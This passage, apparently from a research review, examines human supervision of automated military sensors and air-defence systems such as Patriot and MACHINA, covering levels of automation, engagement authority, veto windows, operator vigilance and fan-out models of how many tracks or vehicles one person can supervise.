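Identity contributes most. If the user has set a threshold of 10, only identity's contribution exceeds it, and the software requests an identification task. The task's priority is the upper end of the risk, 40 + 13 = 53, so uncertainty about a dangerous object raises the priority of the task.

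The second stage scores each sensor by multiplying several factors, including its chance of detecting the object, its accuracy, its availability and the task's priority. The user sets two more factors: a preference for certain sensors and an authorisation between 0 and 1. Because the factors are multiplied, an authorisation of 0 excludes a sensor. A commander could use this setting to keep a radar silent or hold a camera in reserve. The third stage is easy for a camera, which turns and zooms, but much harder for a radar, which needs a suitable waveform and frequency.

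If a sensor fails, the software reassigns its tasks, dropping those for the lowest-risk objects first. The design was conceptual, and van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues did not test it with a crew.

Langheim (2024), in *Operational Value of Information*, a doctoral thesis on sensors for fighter aircraft, also objects to plain information gain because the value of data depends on the mission. But he thinks naval risk formulas are hard to transfer to aircraft that switch between many kinds of mission. He discusses McIntyre's attempt to derive the importance of each sensor task from a network of 91 goals that McIntyre extracted from US Air Force documents, with "To achieve control of the air" at the top and searching, tracking and identifying at the bottom. Langheim criticizes this method because designers have to list all the goals and put a number on every connection between them.

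Instead, he and Benedikt Petermeier, a psychologist, asked experts how accurate the data must be for each pilot task, and which tasks they would associate with each aircraft in a scene, in order of priority. Experts also chose which of two information sets they would rather have, for a series of pairs. The resulting model scores how well the data meet the demand for each quantity, then for each task, then for the whole scene. Its scores matched the experts' choices in 93% of comparisons, including all of those where the experts had a clear preference.

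The model therefore ranks pictures much as the experts do, at least for static moments in one kind of mission. Langheim did not have it steer a sensor as a battle changed. The model also takes the pilot's current needs as an input, so a person or another system has to detect when those needs change.

### Sensors, tasks and goals

A supervisor can direct sensors at three levels, and each leaves more of the choice to software.

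| The person states | Example | The software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor command | Point camera 2 at bearing 040 and zoom in | Only how to carry out the movement |
| A task | Identify track 17 within two minutes | Which sensor to use, when and in which mode |
| A goal with limits | Watch everything within 40 miles of the base; keep radar 1 silent; reserve camera 3 for the escort | Which objects to look at, how often, and which to leave out |

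MACHINA, a prototype that schedules telescopes around the world for the US Space Force, shows the levels clearly. A user enters an objective, such as keeping the catalogue of satellites up to date. The user also gives it a start time, an end time and a priority. The software breaks the objective into "intents", which name a target and its constraints, and turns those into requests to particular telescopes. Users can also enter an intent directly.

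*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight people about MACHINA, which was then in beta testing, though its table of participants lists only seven. Three were testing the software during development, and the others were future users with up to 40 years' experience. The future users were willing to let the software handle scheduling but not set priorities. One said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself." They reasoned that people hear about political events and changes in a commander's intentions that never reach the software.

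The interviewees also wanted to see which objectives had produced a schedule and to simulate it before it took effect, because many observations fail for reasons that users cannot see. One interviewee thought a person should give final approval to every schedule. Another said the existing system would mislabel two satellites if they changed places while no telescope was observing them, the same kind of label swap described in the previous section.

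The interviews covered so few people that they are better for identifying needs than for estimating how common those needs are. Several of the requests are for information that a supervisor would need to check whether the software had followed a goal, so stating the goal was evidently not enough for the interviewees.

### An experiment with people guiding the planner

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues measured what human guidance adds. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The task was to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

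Planning was decentralised, with each vehicle carrying its own planner. Vehicles bid for tasks according to how much the tasks would improve their schedules, and the highest bidder won. A vehicle with spare time searched for new targets, but it planned only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with path length. Participants labelled the targets, approved weapon launches and could order a search of any area. They also had to approve every new schedule, and could ask the software to fit in other tasks before approving it.

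After about half an hour of training, 31 people each did three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. Only nine reviewed the schedules when prompted, as instructed. The main analysis covers those nine, who changed the proposed schedule about a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues compared them with a "perfectly obedient" operator who ran 27 trials, accepted every schedule and never ordered a search.

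The nine found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and over 20% more at every interval. They also searched up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. At 120 seconds the advantage in area disappeared, probably because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next schedule, which left the vehicles more time to search on their own. Cummings and colleagues attribute the advantage in targets to people's judgement of where to search and when to go back.

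The software kept its tracks 79% to 99% of the time, and the nine people made no measurable difference to this. They also did not destroy more hostile targets. Once someone had labelled a target hostile, the armed drone followed it until the order came.

The 50% figure describes only the best results of the nine participants who cooperated, and they performed significantly better than the other 22. None of the nine had military experience, and the participants who did tended to distrust unmanned vehicles, which is a problem for a system with military users. Unlike the nine, the obedient operator accepted every schedule and never ordered a search, so the experiment did not separate the effects of these two kinds of intervention.

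### How much control goals give

Cummings and colleagues call their interface goal-based, but "search this area in this time window" is a task as the table above defines it. The obedient operator was closer to a supervisor who sets only goals, and found fewer targets. This result is the most direct evidence against the claim that such a supervisor still controls what the sensors see, although it comes from one operator and one simulated mission.

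The claim holds best for hard limits. If a supervisor sets a radar's authorisation to zero, the software cannot use it, and anyone can check that the radar is silent. The effects of changing priorities and penalties are less predictable. In the example of the approaching aircraft, a mistake in either direction carried a penalty of 100. A commander who wants to stress the danger of hostile aircraft might keep that penalty for treating a hostile aircraft as friendly, but lower the penalty for treating a friendly one as hostile to 10. The software can then label the aircraft hostile without looking, at an expected penalty of only 5. Looking would reduce that to 2.75, so the value of a look falls from 45 to 2.25, a twentieth of what it was, although the commander meant to make the system more alert.

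Giving a vehicle low priority can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Newman and DeSena report one simulated run over Kabul with eight vehicles, two of them hostile, and three drones. To avoid wasting effort, the routing software multiplied the value of watching a vehicle by the probability that it was hostile. One drone's camera could tell hostile vehicles from neutral ones with 95% accuracy. If a hostile vehicle's probability starts at 25% and the camera wrongly reports the vehicle as neutral, the probability drops to 1.7%. A correct report on the next look would restore it to 25%, but the value of that look has fallen to about a fifteenth of what it was, so a busy system may not take it.

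In the actual run, the software found both hostile vehicles and labelled them correctly, and it mostly stopped following neutral vehicles once it had classified them. It picked up the first hostile vehicle at a crossroads where the designers had placed one of 12 pseudo-tracks in the city. When the two hostile vehicles parked together, the software swapped their tracks, which did little harm because both were hostile. One run is not enough to estimate how often the software would dismiss a hostile vehicle as neutral.

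A supervisor would struggle to notice such a mistake by watching the sensors move. Newman and DeSena found the drones' routes sensible, but the second-by-second pointing of the cameras "much harder to intuitively understand". Van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues expected a similar problem at sea. If designers prepare plans for a set of scenarios, the user can see which one is active and change it. Software that searches an unlimited range of plans may cope better with surprises, but the team thought it would be hard to explain to the user which options it was evaluating.

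Requiring supervisors to approve every plan may not return control to them, since 22 of the 31 participants in the planner experiment did not consistently review plans when prompted. Another option is to let the software make only small changes to a plan that people have already approved. Newman and DeSena's laboratory built a prototype of this kind for the network that tracks satellites. It starts from the official daily plan and changes it as little as possible to respond to urgent events, such as a launch or a lost satellite.

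Some of MACHINA's future users asked for two simpler figures: how often the sensors return to an object, and how much of the time they miss the required rate. With these, a supervisor could set a rule such as "look at every track, including neutral ones, at least once every five minutes" and see when the software breaks it.

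## Levels of automation and the authority to decide

When a system can launch missiles as well as direct sensors, commanders must specify more exactly what the software may do without an operator's approval and what happens if the operator does nothing.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known way to describe these arrangements came from work on remote-controlled submersibles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table paraphrases a later version, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce for air defence, and adds what each level might mean for a missile launch.

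| Level | What the computer does | In a missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew picks the target and works out the shot |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen shows every target within reach |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the three most urgent |
| 4 | Suggests one | It marks the target to engage first |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | The missile leaves when the operator presses a button |
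| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The missile leaves when a countdown ends |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The crew learns of each launch afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The crew has to look up what the system fired at |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it is programmed to | The crew may or may not hear of a launch |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | The crew has no part in the launch |

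Levels 2 to 4 of the scale concern the advice the system gives, levels 5 and 6 concern permission to act, and levels 7 to 9 concern what it tells the person afterwards. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 5 and its automatic mode to level 6.

A level of automation describes a single decision better than it describes a whole system. Patriot's radar searches the sky without anyone steering the beam, so even when a crew approves every launch, the system is highly automated in other respects.

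### Patriot, stage by stage

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It rates the level of automation at each stage separately, so a system can be high on one and low on another.

Patriot suits the scheme because its crew has two separate settings. Engagement can be semi-automatic or automatic, and identification can be manual or automatic. Here is a rough rating for the two extreme combinations, using Sheridan's numbers:

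| Stage | Manual identification, semi-automatic engagement | Automatic identification, automatic engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering (search and tracking) | 7 or higher | 7 or higher |
| Analysing (labelling the track) | 1 to 4 | 7 |
| Choosing (which target to engage) | 4 | 6 |
| Acting (launch) | 5 | 6 |

In the mixed combinations, the crew controls one decision more closely than the other. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, a person approves every launch, but software has decided that the aircraft is hostile. With manual identification and automatic engagement, a person has labelled the aircraft, but the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the launch rules admit only tracks labelled hostile, no missile leaves without a human judgement about that particular aircraft. The crew therefore has more control over identification in the second case, which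 a comparison of the launch stages alone would miss.

Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's engagements of friendly aircraft to misclassified tracks, so those errors arose in the analysis stage, before anyone approved or vetoed an engagement.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also intended the scheme to help designers choose levels of automation. In Hawley and colleagues' summary, designers should consider the automation's reliability, the consequences of a failure, and the effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, trust and skill. They should keep the operator actively involved even if a fully automatic system would, in theory, perform better. This is a difficult trade-off in air defence, where lower performance may let an attacking missile through.

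### Sharing control and trading it

People and computers can share control or trade it. Under shared control, both work at the same time on different parts of a job. For example, the computer updates the tracks while the operator requests an IFF reply and decides on a label. Under traded control, one hands the job to the other. A Patriot crew trades control when it switches to automatic mode as ballistic missiles approach.

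Shared control requires designers to decide who does which task, whereas the harder decision in traded control is when the operator should hand control to the computer and when to take it back. A crew that returns to semi-automatic mode during a raid needs to know at once which launches now await its approval and which have already gone ahead. Otherwise the operator may assume that the computer is still dealing with a missile when it is waiting for a button press.

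In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) compared traded control to a car's cruise control or an aircraft's autopilot. Traded control relieves the operator of some tasks but creates others, because somebody has to program, engage and disengage the aid. In air defence, this extra work is likely to come when the crew is busiest.

### In the loop and on the loop

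At level 5, with a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. At level 6, with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted, undecided or cut off, a level 5 system therefore does not launch, and a level 6 system does. Not launching protects friendly aircraft but leaves the base exposed, while launching defends the base at the risk of hitting friendly aircraft.

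"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a single action, although people often apply them to a whole system. A battery can have a human in the loop for aircraft and on the loop for ballistic missiles during the same raid. At level 7, a person watching the screen can prevent the next launch but not the one that has just happened, and some would still call that "on the loop".

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that, for AI systems in general, "human in the loop" covers very different set-ups, which can fail in ways the human often cannot control. The Carnegie Council, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, recommends asking what the phrase means for a specific system. For a missile battery, the answer should at least identify the action, what happens if the operator does not respond, and how much time the operator has to respond.

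### Who may label, fire and change the rules

Engagement authority, the right to order fire, is easy to confuse with the right to label a track and the right to change the system's mode or rules. Different people may hold these rights, sometimes in different places.

*JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint manual on countering air and missile threats, treats identification, commit and engagement authority as separate rights. Commit authority is the right to assign a fighter or a battery to a target, but it does not include permission to fire. The commander of a joint force typically delegates all three rights to the air defence commander, who can pass them further down.

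Suppose an officer at a regional centre labels track 17 hostile and sends the label to a battery over the data link. The battery's commander has engagement authority and gives the order to fire, so the decision is formally the commander's. But if standing orders require the battery to engage hostile aircraft, and nothing on its own screens contradicts the label, the officer at the centre has largely made the decision.

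A change to the rules has a wider effect, because it applies to aircraft that nobody has seen yet. For example, a system might label aircraft "assumed friendly" inside a safe corridor ten miles wide. After an intruder uses the corridor, someone narrows it to six miles. A returning pilot who hasn't heard of the change flies four miles from the centre line, inside the old corridor but outside the new one. The aircraft loses its label, although the person who moved the boundary never looked at it. If the battery is also in automatic mode, whoever selected that mode has helped decide the outcome too. A record of only who ordered the launch would omit both the person who moved the boundary and the person who selected the mode.

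### Orders given in advance

Commanders restrict engagement authority with weapons control orders, which tell crews how much evidence they need before firing. The three standard orders are:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at aircraft that someone has positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any aircraft that nobody has positively identified as friendly.

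The orders differ most in how they treat unknown aircraft. In the earlier example of 100 aircraft, an average of 14.5 did not answer on IFF, and 4.5 of those were friendly. If IFF is the only evidence, a crew under "weapons free" may fire at all 14.5. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at none of them, because a missing reply does not positively identify an aircraft as hostile. The ten hostile aircraft can then continue. Other rules of engagement still apply in both cases. The order can therefore change whether an operator may fire at a track, even when the equipment and level of automation stay the same.

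In automatic mode, designers or crews have to translate the order into labels that qualify a track for engagement. If they translated "weapons free" literally, a track labelled "unknown" would qualify, and the system could start a countdown against an aircraft that neither a person nor the system had identified.

Commanders can also delegate authority for a particular zone, period or type of target. For example, an order might allow a battery, between 02:00 and 06:00, to engage ballistic missiles heading for the base without asking, but require it to get the regional commander's permission before firing at any aircraft. *JP 3-01* provides for authority limited by time, scope or operation. When there is no active conflict, authority to engage may stay with the theatre's air defence commander. Once fighting is under way or imminent, it may pass to regional or sector commanders.

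Commanders decide early because defenders don't choose when an attack begins. *FM 3-01* (2020), the US Army's manual on air and missile defence, acknowledges that the attacker holds the initiative at the start. But a commander who delegates in advance judges a class of targets without seeing the particular target. Whether this counts as human control in law and policy is disputed.

The limits on zone and target type also depend on the tracker's accuracy. The system checks the zone against the track's estimated position and the target type against its label. An aircraft that turned away three missed scans ago may be more than five miles from its symbol, so the symbol can be inside the permitted zone when the aircraft is outside it. If the classifier mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the system applies the missile rule, which does not require asking the regional commander. The time limit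 does not depend on the tracker, and it ends the delegation even if the commander loses contact with the battery and cannot withdraw it.

### A veto window of 35 seconds

The veto window is the time in which a person can stop an action that the system will otherwise carry out. Its length depends on the target's speed and on everything else that has to happen before impact. Suppose that a radar first detects a missile 24 km away, flying straight towards the base at 300 metres per second:

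$$\frac{24{,}000\ \text{m}}{300\ \text{m/s}} = 80\ \text{s}$$

The system needs 20 seconds to form the track and classify it. The defending missile also needs time to reach its target, so the last useful launch is 25 seconds before impact, when the attacker is still 7.5 km away. This leaves

$$80 - 20 - 25 = 35\ \text{s}$$

If four such missiles arrive together and the operator handles them in turn, the operator has 8.75 seconds for each. The result is sensitive to small changes, as the table shows. The last useful launch is 25 seconds before impact in every row.

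| Change to the example | Window | For each of four tracks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 s | 8.75 s |
| Detection at 30 km | 55 s | 13.75 s |
| Tracking and classification take 10 s | 45 s | 11.25 s |
| Missiles fly at 400 m/s | 15 s | 3.75 s |
| The crew must first make a 20-second call to headquarters about all four | 15 s | 3.75 s |

At 600 metres per second the missile arrives in 40 seconds, but the other steps take 45. The window closes before the label appears, so the only way to use the weapon is to speed up those steps or detect the missile earlier. In the last row, one call takes more than half of the original window, which helps to explain why commanders delegate engagement authority downwards. *JP 3-01* likewise stresses that short engagement windows require authority to be clear beforehand.

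Suppose the operator needs 12 seconds to check a track properly. Two checks take 24 seconds, and a third would end at 36, one second too late. With a human in the loop who approves nothing unchecked, the battery can engage at most two of the four missiles. With a human on the loop, it can also fire at the other two before anyone has finished checking them. If one of those two is actually a mislabeled friendly aircraft, the operator will not have had time to use the veto.

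The 35-second figure assumes that the software waits until the last useful moment to fire. An earlier launch may leave time for another shot if the first misses, so the crew has a sound reason to shorten the countdown. If the system fires ten seconds after classification, the operator has ten seconds for all four tracks, though the engagement is still at level 6.

### What the levels leave out

Critics argue that the scales treat control as a fixed quantity, so the person must lose whatever control the computer gains. In practice, the person and the computer depend on each other. Two consoles might both require approval for every launch, which puts both at level 5 for launching. One displays the word "hostile" and a button. The other also shows how old the last detection is, where the label came from and whether the track recently crossed another. The second console's software does more work,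 and the operator has more control as a result, because only that console gives the operator a way to catch a swapped label.

Automatic identification also depends on people, who must keep the corridors and the lists of friendly flights up to date. A high rating for the analysis stage doesn't reflect this work. Hawley and colleagues cite a version of this objection from 1963, when a researcher named Jordan argued that designers should stop comparing people with machines task by task and treat them as complementary parts that do the tasks together.

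Defenders can reply that the levels were never meant to be relied on so heavily. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected. Rating the four stages separately also removes part of the difficulty, since a designer can automate the analysis heavily and leave the launch to a person. *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, instead of giving each task entirely to either a person or a machine.

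This reply has some experimental support. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and a partial arrangement in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under the partial arrangement than under full automation, and the study recommends leaving the final release to them. But control of the final release is supposed to let pilots refuse to fire at a target the computer has misidentified, and a faster response on a monitoring task is weaker evidence that this works than an actual refusal would be.

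## Attention, workload and how many tracks one person can supervise

A person can refuse a launch only after noticing that something is wrong with the target, and in an air-defence post they may have to do so after many uneventful hours. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, report that Patriot operators in a theatre of operations typically work shifts of 12 to 24 hours. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that in 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the US Army's chief of air defence, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he also suspected that crews did not take in the information on their screens.

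### Watching while nothing happens

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss things. In his clock test, a pointer moved one step every second around a blank face. It skipped ahead twelve times in twenty minutes, and the watcher had to report each skip. Some people watched for two hours.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews Mackworth's work and the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found a clear drop in performance after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on results reduced or removed the drop, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, thirty-second interruptions every five minutes also helped markedly.

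Researchers still disagree about what it is that declines. The dispute turns on sensitivity, written $d'$, which measures how well a person tells real targets from everything else. It is calculated from the share of real targets the person reports and the share of harmless events the person reports by mistake:

$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

Here $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The table shows three ways reports might decline for a watcher who begins with a sensitivity of 2.0.

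| Watcher | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Sees as well, but reports only when surer | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Sees less well | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Ignores the screen a fifth of the time | 67% | 13% | 1.6 |

Counting hits alone cannot distinguish these cases. Of two experiments published in 1963, one found that watchers became more cautious and the other that they lost sensitivity. Some researchers argued that the pace of the task explained the difference, with caution dominating when events are slow and sensitivity falling when they are fast. Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity, partly because watchers in many studies raise so few false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of common test designs. A watcher who looks away also produces figures that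 resemble a loss of sensitivity, as the last row shows.

Watchers who have become cautious about reporting still see the oddity and might mention it if a colleague asked about doubtful tracks, but those who have stopped looking need relief or an alarm.

Supervisors can't be relied on to stay attentive for even a quiet half hour. In October 2025, *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reported two experiments, each about 12 minutes long, in which people tracked a target in a driving task while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Performance declined within that time, and the decline began at different points on different measures, especially when targets came faster. The clock test may also overestimate how well a modern supervisor would do, because a skipping pointer is much easier to notice than a swapped label on a smooth track.

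### Seeing, understanding and predicting

Even an alert operator can misunderstand the situation. Psychologists divide situation awareness into three levels: perception, understanding and projection. Suppose track 17 has had no detection for three scans. The operator perceives this by reading the age of the last detection, understands it by realising that the symbol's position is now a guess, and projects by foreseeing that the symbol will enter the firing zone in forty seconds, whether or not the aircraft does.

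Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured the delays caused by loss of situation awareness. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They had to redirect the drones when plans changed, which happened seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Three people used each of four aids: a text table, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, and a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

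The drones waited an average of 263.7 seconds because operators had not noticed a problem, 81.5 seconds while operators worked on it, and 35.0 seconds in a queue behind other drones. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

The recommendations did not solve this. People who had them became absorbed in smoothing out predicted busy periods and neglected drones that needed attention at once. In the harder session, they left problems unnoticed for significantly longer than people with the veto system did. Only three people used each aid, so this comparison is weak evidence. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so the measured times may include periods when someone had noticed a problem and was silently thinking about it. The measure also doesn't show which of the three levels had failed.

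### Switching tasks and keeping skills

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of tests with experienced military operators. In one, an unmanned ground vehicle moved along a border fence at 7 km/h while about 100 obstacles, hazards and faults occurred in an hour. Six people worked in pairs, with one driving and the other watching the fence. Three others then did both jobs alone, and the same three later watched the cameras of five vehicles without driving any of them.

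| Arrangement | Time to spot a hazard on the fence | Hazards missed | Time to spot an obstacle | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drives, one watches | 3 s | 2% | 4 s | 3% |
| One person does both | 9 s | 5% | 7 s | 6% |
| One person watches five vehicles | 4.5 s | 3% | 5 s | 4% |

Adding a second kind of task to one vehicle slowed people more than adding four vehicles to a single task. Porat and colleagues attribute this to switching between tasks. The pairs had a different problem, because the driver could stop only after the watcher spoke up. Three people are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, and the participants may have improved with practice before the last test. Even so, a tripled response time is a large effect for an air-defence operator managing both system settings and fire control, an arrangement Patriot crews call double-hatting.

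Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight such problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 as the worst score. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, followed by failure to combine critical information at 5.6, a poor grasp of one's own role at 5.1, and fixation on one piece of information at 4.8. Double-hatting came last at 2.8, just below automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Many of the soldiers regarded double-hatting as an inevitable part of the job.

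The team identified six skills from the interviews and earlier research: working as a crew, making decisions, interpreting data, maintaining situation awareness, operating the system and staying vigilant. Army training tested system operation mainly as a sequence of correct settings, so soldiers could know which setting to change without knowing how the change affected the radar or the tracks. They said they had learned much of the rest by themselves on deployment. The 15 operators in the sample averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers.

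These rankings are opinions, and nobody checked them against the crews' performance. They are also only indirect evidence of skill decay, the loss of abilities that a person rarely uses. Drzymala and colleagues warn that vigilance may fade over time and leave soldiers more dependent on the automation. They add that crews can seldom practise vigilance at home because exercises don't include long quiet watches. But they did not retest anyone after a gap, so the study does not show how fast a crew loses the ability to identify a track by hand. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making With the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop program meant to give less experienced crews more practice with complex firing decisions.

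### The fan-out formula

Commanders and designers have long wanted a number: how many systems can one person supervise? Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, worked on the best-known answer. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without help, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right. Fan-out is then

$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

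If a vehicle can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can help six others in the meantime, so the fan-out is seven. This assumes that each vehicle asks for help at the exact moment the previous one is finished. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction. If each vehicle also waits 20 seconds before the operator turns to it, the result is

$$\text{FO} = \frac{120}{20 + 20} + 1 = 4$$

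Adding the wait times from the harder session to the formula reduced predicted capacity by 36% with the veto system and by up to 67% with the other aids. Even these reduced capacities are presented as upper limits.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found a further source of error in neglect time, which mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who checks the vehicle that can run alone for 120 seconds after only 60 gets a fan-out of four from the original formula, even if no vehicle ever has to wait. An operator who leaves it for 180 seconds lets it perform badly for the last 60. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both predicted that people could manage more robots than they did, and the gap between potential and actual fan-out grew as operators' estimates of the robots' abilities became less accurate.

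*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite result, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. But it relies on mathematics and simulation, and a simulated supervisor probably does not misjudge or overlook robots. The paper also found that the maximum depends on the order in which the operator serves the robots and on variation in neglect and interaction times.

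### Why delay grows near full use

The fan-out formula is supposed to predict how many vehicles one person can supervise, but the waiting time it uses depends on that number. Queuing theory deals with this dependence directly. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy version in which tasks are the customers, and people, software and vehicles are the servers. In its test scenario, one operator defends an oil platform. Each contact first waits for a surface vessel to reach it and for the operator to identify it from a picture. Hostile contacts then join a second queue for an underwater vehicle that can attack them. The same operator serves both queues, so a burst of identifications delays the attacks.

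The simplest model has one server, tasks that arrive at random, and service times that vary widely around an average $S$. If $\rho$ is the share of time the operator is busy, the average wait before service is

$$W = S\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For tasks that take 20 seconds on average, this gives:

| Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 s |
| 70% | 47 s |
| 80% | 80 s |
| 90% | 180 s |
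| 95% | 380 s |

Operators can clear a backlog only in their spare time. An operator who is busy 90% of the time has six seconds a minute to catch up, and one who is busy 95% of the time has three, so the backlog from a chance cluster of tasks takes about twice as long to clear. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

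The seven vehicles in the first fan-out example need 140 seconds of attention in every 140-second cycle, which leaves no spare time. If their requests come at random instead of in perfect rotation, each vehicle waits about 32 seconds on average. With that wait, the fan-out formula gives a limit of only 3.3 vehicles, so seven is too many. With four vehicles, the wait drops to about 11 seconds each and the limit rises to 4.9, so four is workable.

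### Why some researchers dropped the question

Porat and colleagues began by looking for the number of drones one operator could supervise. Five experienced operators first checked the technical health of five drones against a paper list, which took five minutes per drone and exhausted them within an hour. The team then redesigned the display in steps. Once the screen marked abnormal values and showed one status symbol per drone, operators could supervise about 15, although in one version they felt they were losing control at the 17th. When the team added graphs that helped operators find the cause of a fault, diagnosis time fell from an average of 13 minutes to under five in most cases. But the number of drones they could supervise fell to ten, because they now spent longer investigating.

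Running missions was harder than checking drone health. When ten operators tried to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven gave up before the end. Porat and colleagues then compared a single operator who had software aids with a team of three who had none, giving each side three drones. The team missed 1% of vehicles entering or leaving a building, compared with 3% for the single operator. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of three and a half. Neither arrangement worked well with four drones.

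The number of drones one person could supervise depended on the task, the display and how far the camera views overlapped, and a parallel study found that drones beyond the fourth added little to the mission. The researchers therefore turned to how several operators should divide and hand over work among several drones. Other researchers had already argued that being able to design for a high ratio of drones to operators is not a reason to do so.

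Work from 2026 supports doubts about a universal limit on how many robots or tracks one person can supervise. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, people herded an average of 20 out of 25 simulated swarm members into a pen by guiding a helper robot, but only 10 by direct control. *GURU* (2026) describes US military field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, though their measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. US civil rules still limit a remote pilot to one small aircraft at a time without a waiver.

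Workload also depends on how many objects the operator was following a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 moving drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers reported its colour and rated their workload. After a small drop in the number of drones, workload tended to stay higher than when the number had not changed. This effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell when that change was an increase. The participants were online volunteers, and software could easily flag a missing drone, so the clips test the capacity to follow many objects more than a supervisor's job. If the effect carries over to real operations, a crew that has just fought off part of a raid may still be under strain when the number of remaining tracks looks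 manageable.

### From vehicles to tracks

The number of vehicles one person can supervise does not translate into a number of tracks. A supervised drone belongs to the operator's own side, follows a known plan and can report a fault, whereas a track often represents somebody else's aircraft. The track's neglect time can end without warning when that aircraft turns or crosses another.

Most tracks need no attention. Suppose a screen shows 200 tracks, and 5% of them need a 12-second check in any three minutes. Those 10 checks take 120 of the 180 seconds, so the operator is busy 67% of the time. If a raid or a failed IFF link raises the share to 10%, the checks take 240 seconds and the operator cannot finish them in time, even though there are still only 200 tracks.

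*Human-Machine Interaction With Multiple Autonomous Sensors* (Murray, 1995) offers some evidence that sensors and objects impose different loads. Six people looked at still images from one to three simulated security robots and marked the intruders' positions on a plan of the building. Average response time rose from 5.96 seconds with one display to 11.61 with three. But once Murray allowed for the number of intruder images and whether they showed the same intruder, the number of displays explained almost nothing more. People took 8.53 seconds when all the images showed one intruder and 16.59 when each showed a different one. Images from mobile robots took 12.15 seconds, compared with 8.91 for fixed ones, because people had to work out again where each camera was. The design did not include every combination of conditions, so it could not fully separate the effects.

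Operators also have to check for confusion between tracks. Twenty tracks form 190 pairs, and the two tracks in any pair might be duplicates or might swap labels if they cross. Software can rule out most pairs by distance, but a tight formation leaves many for the operator to consider.

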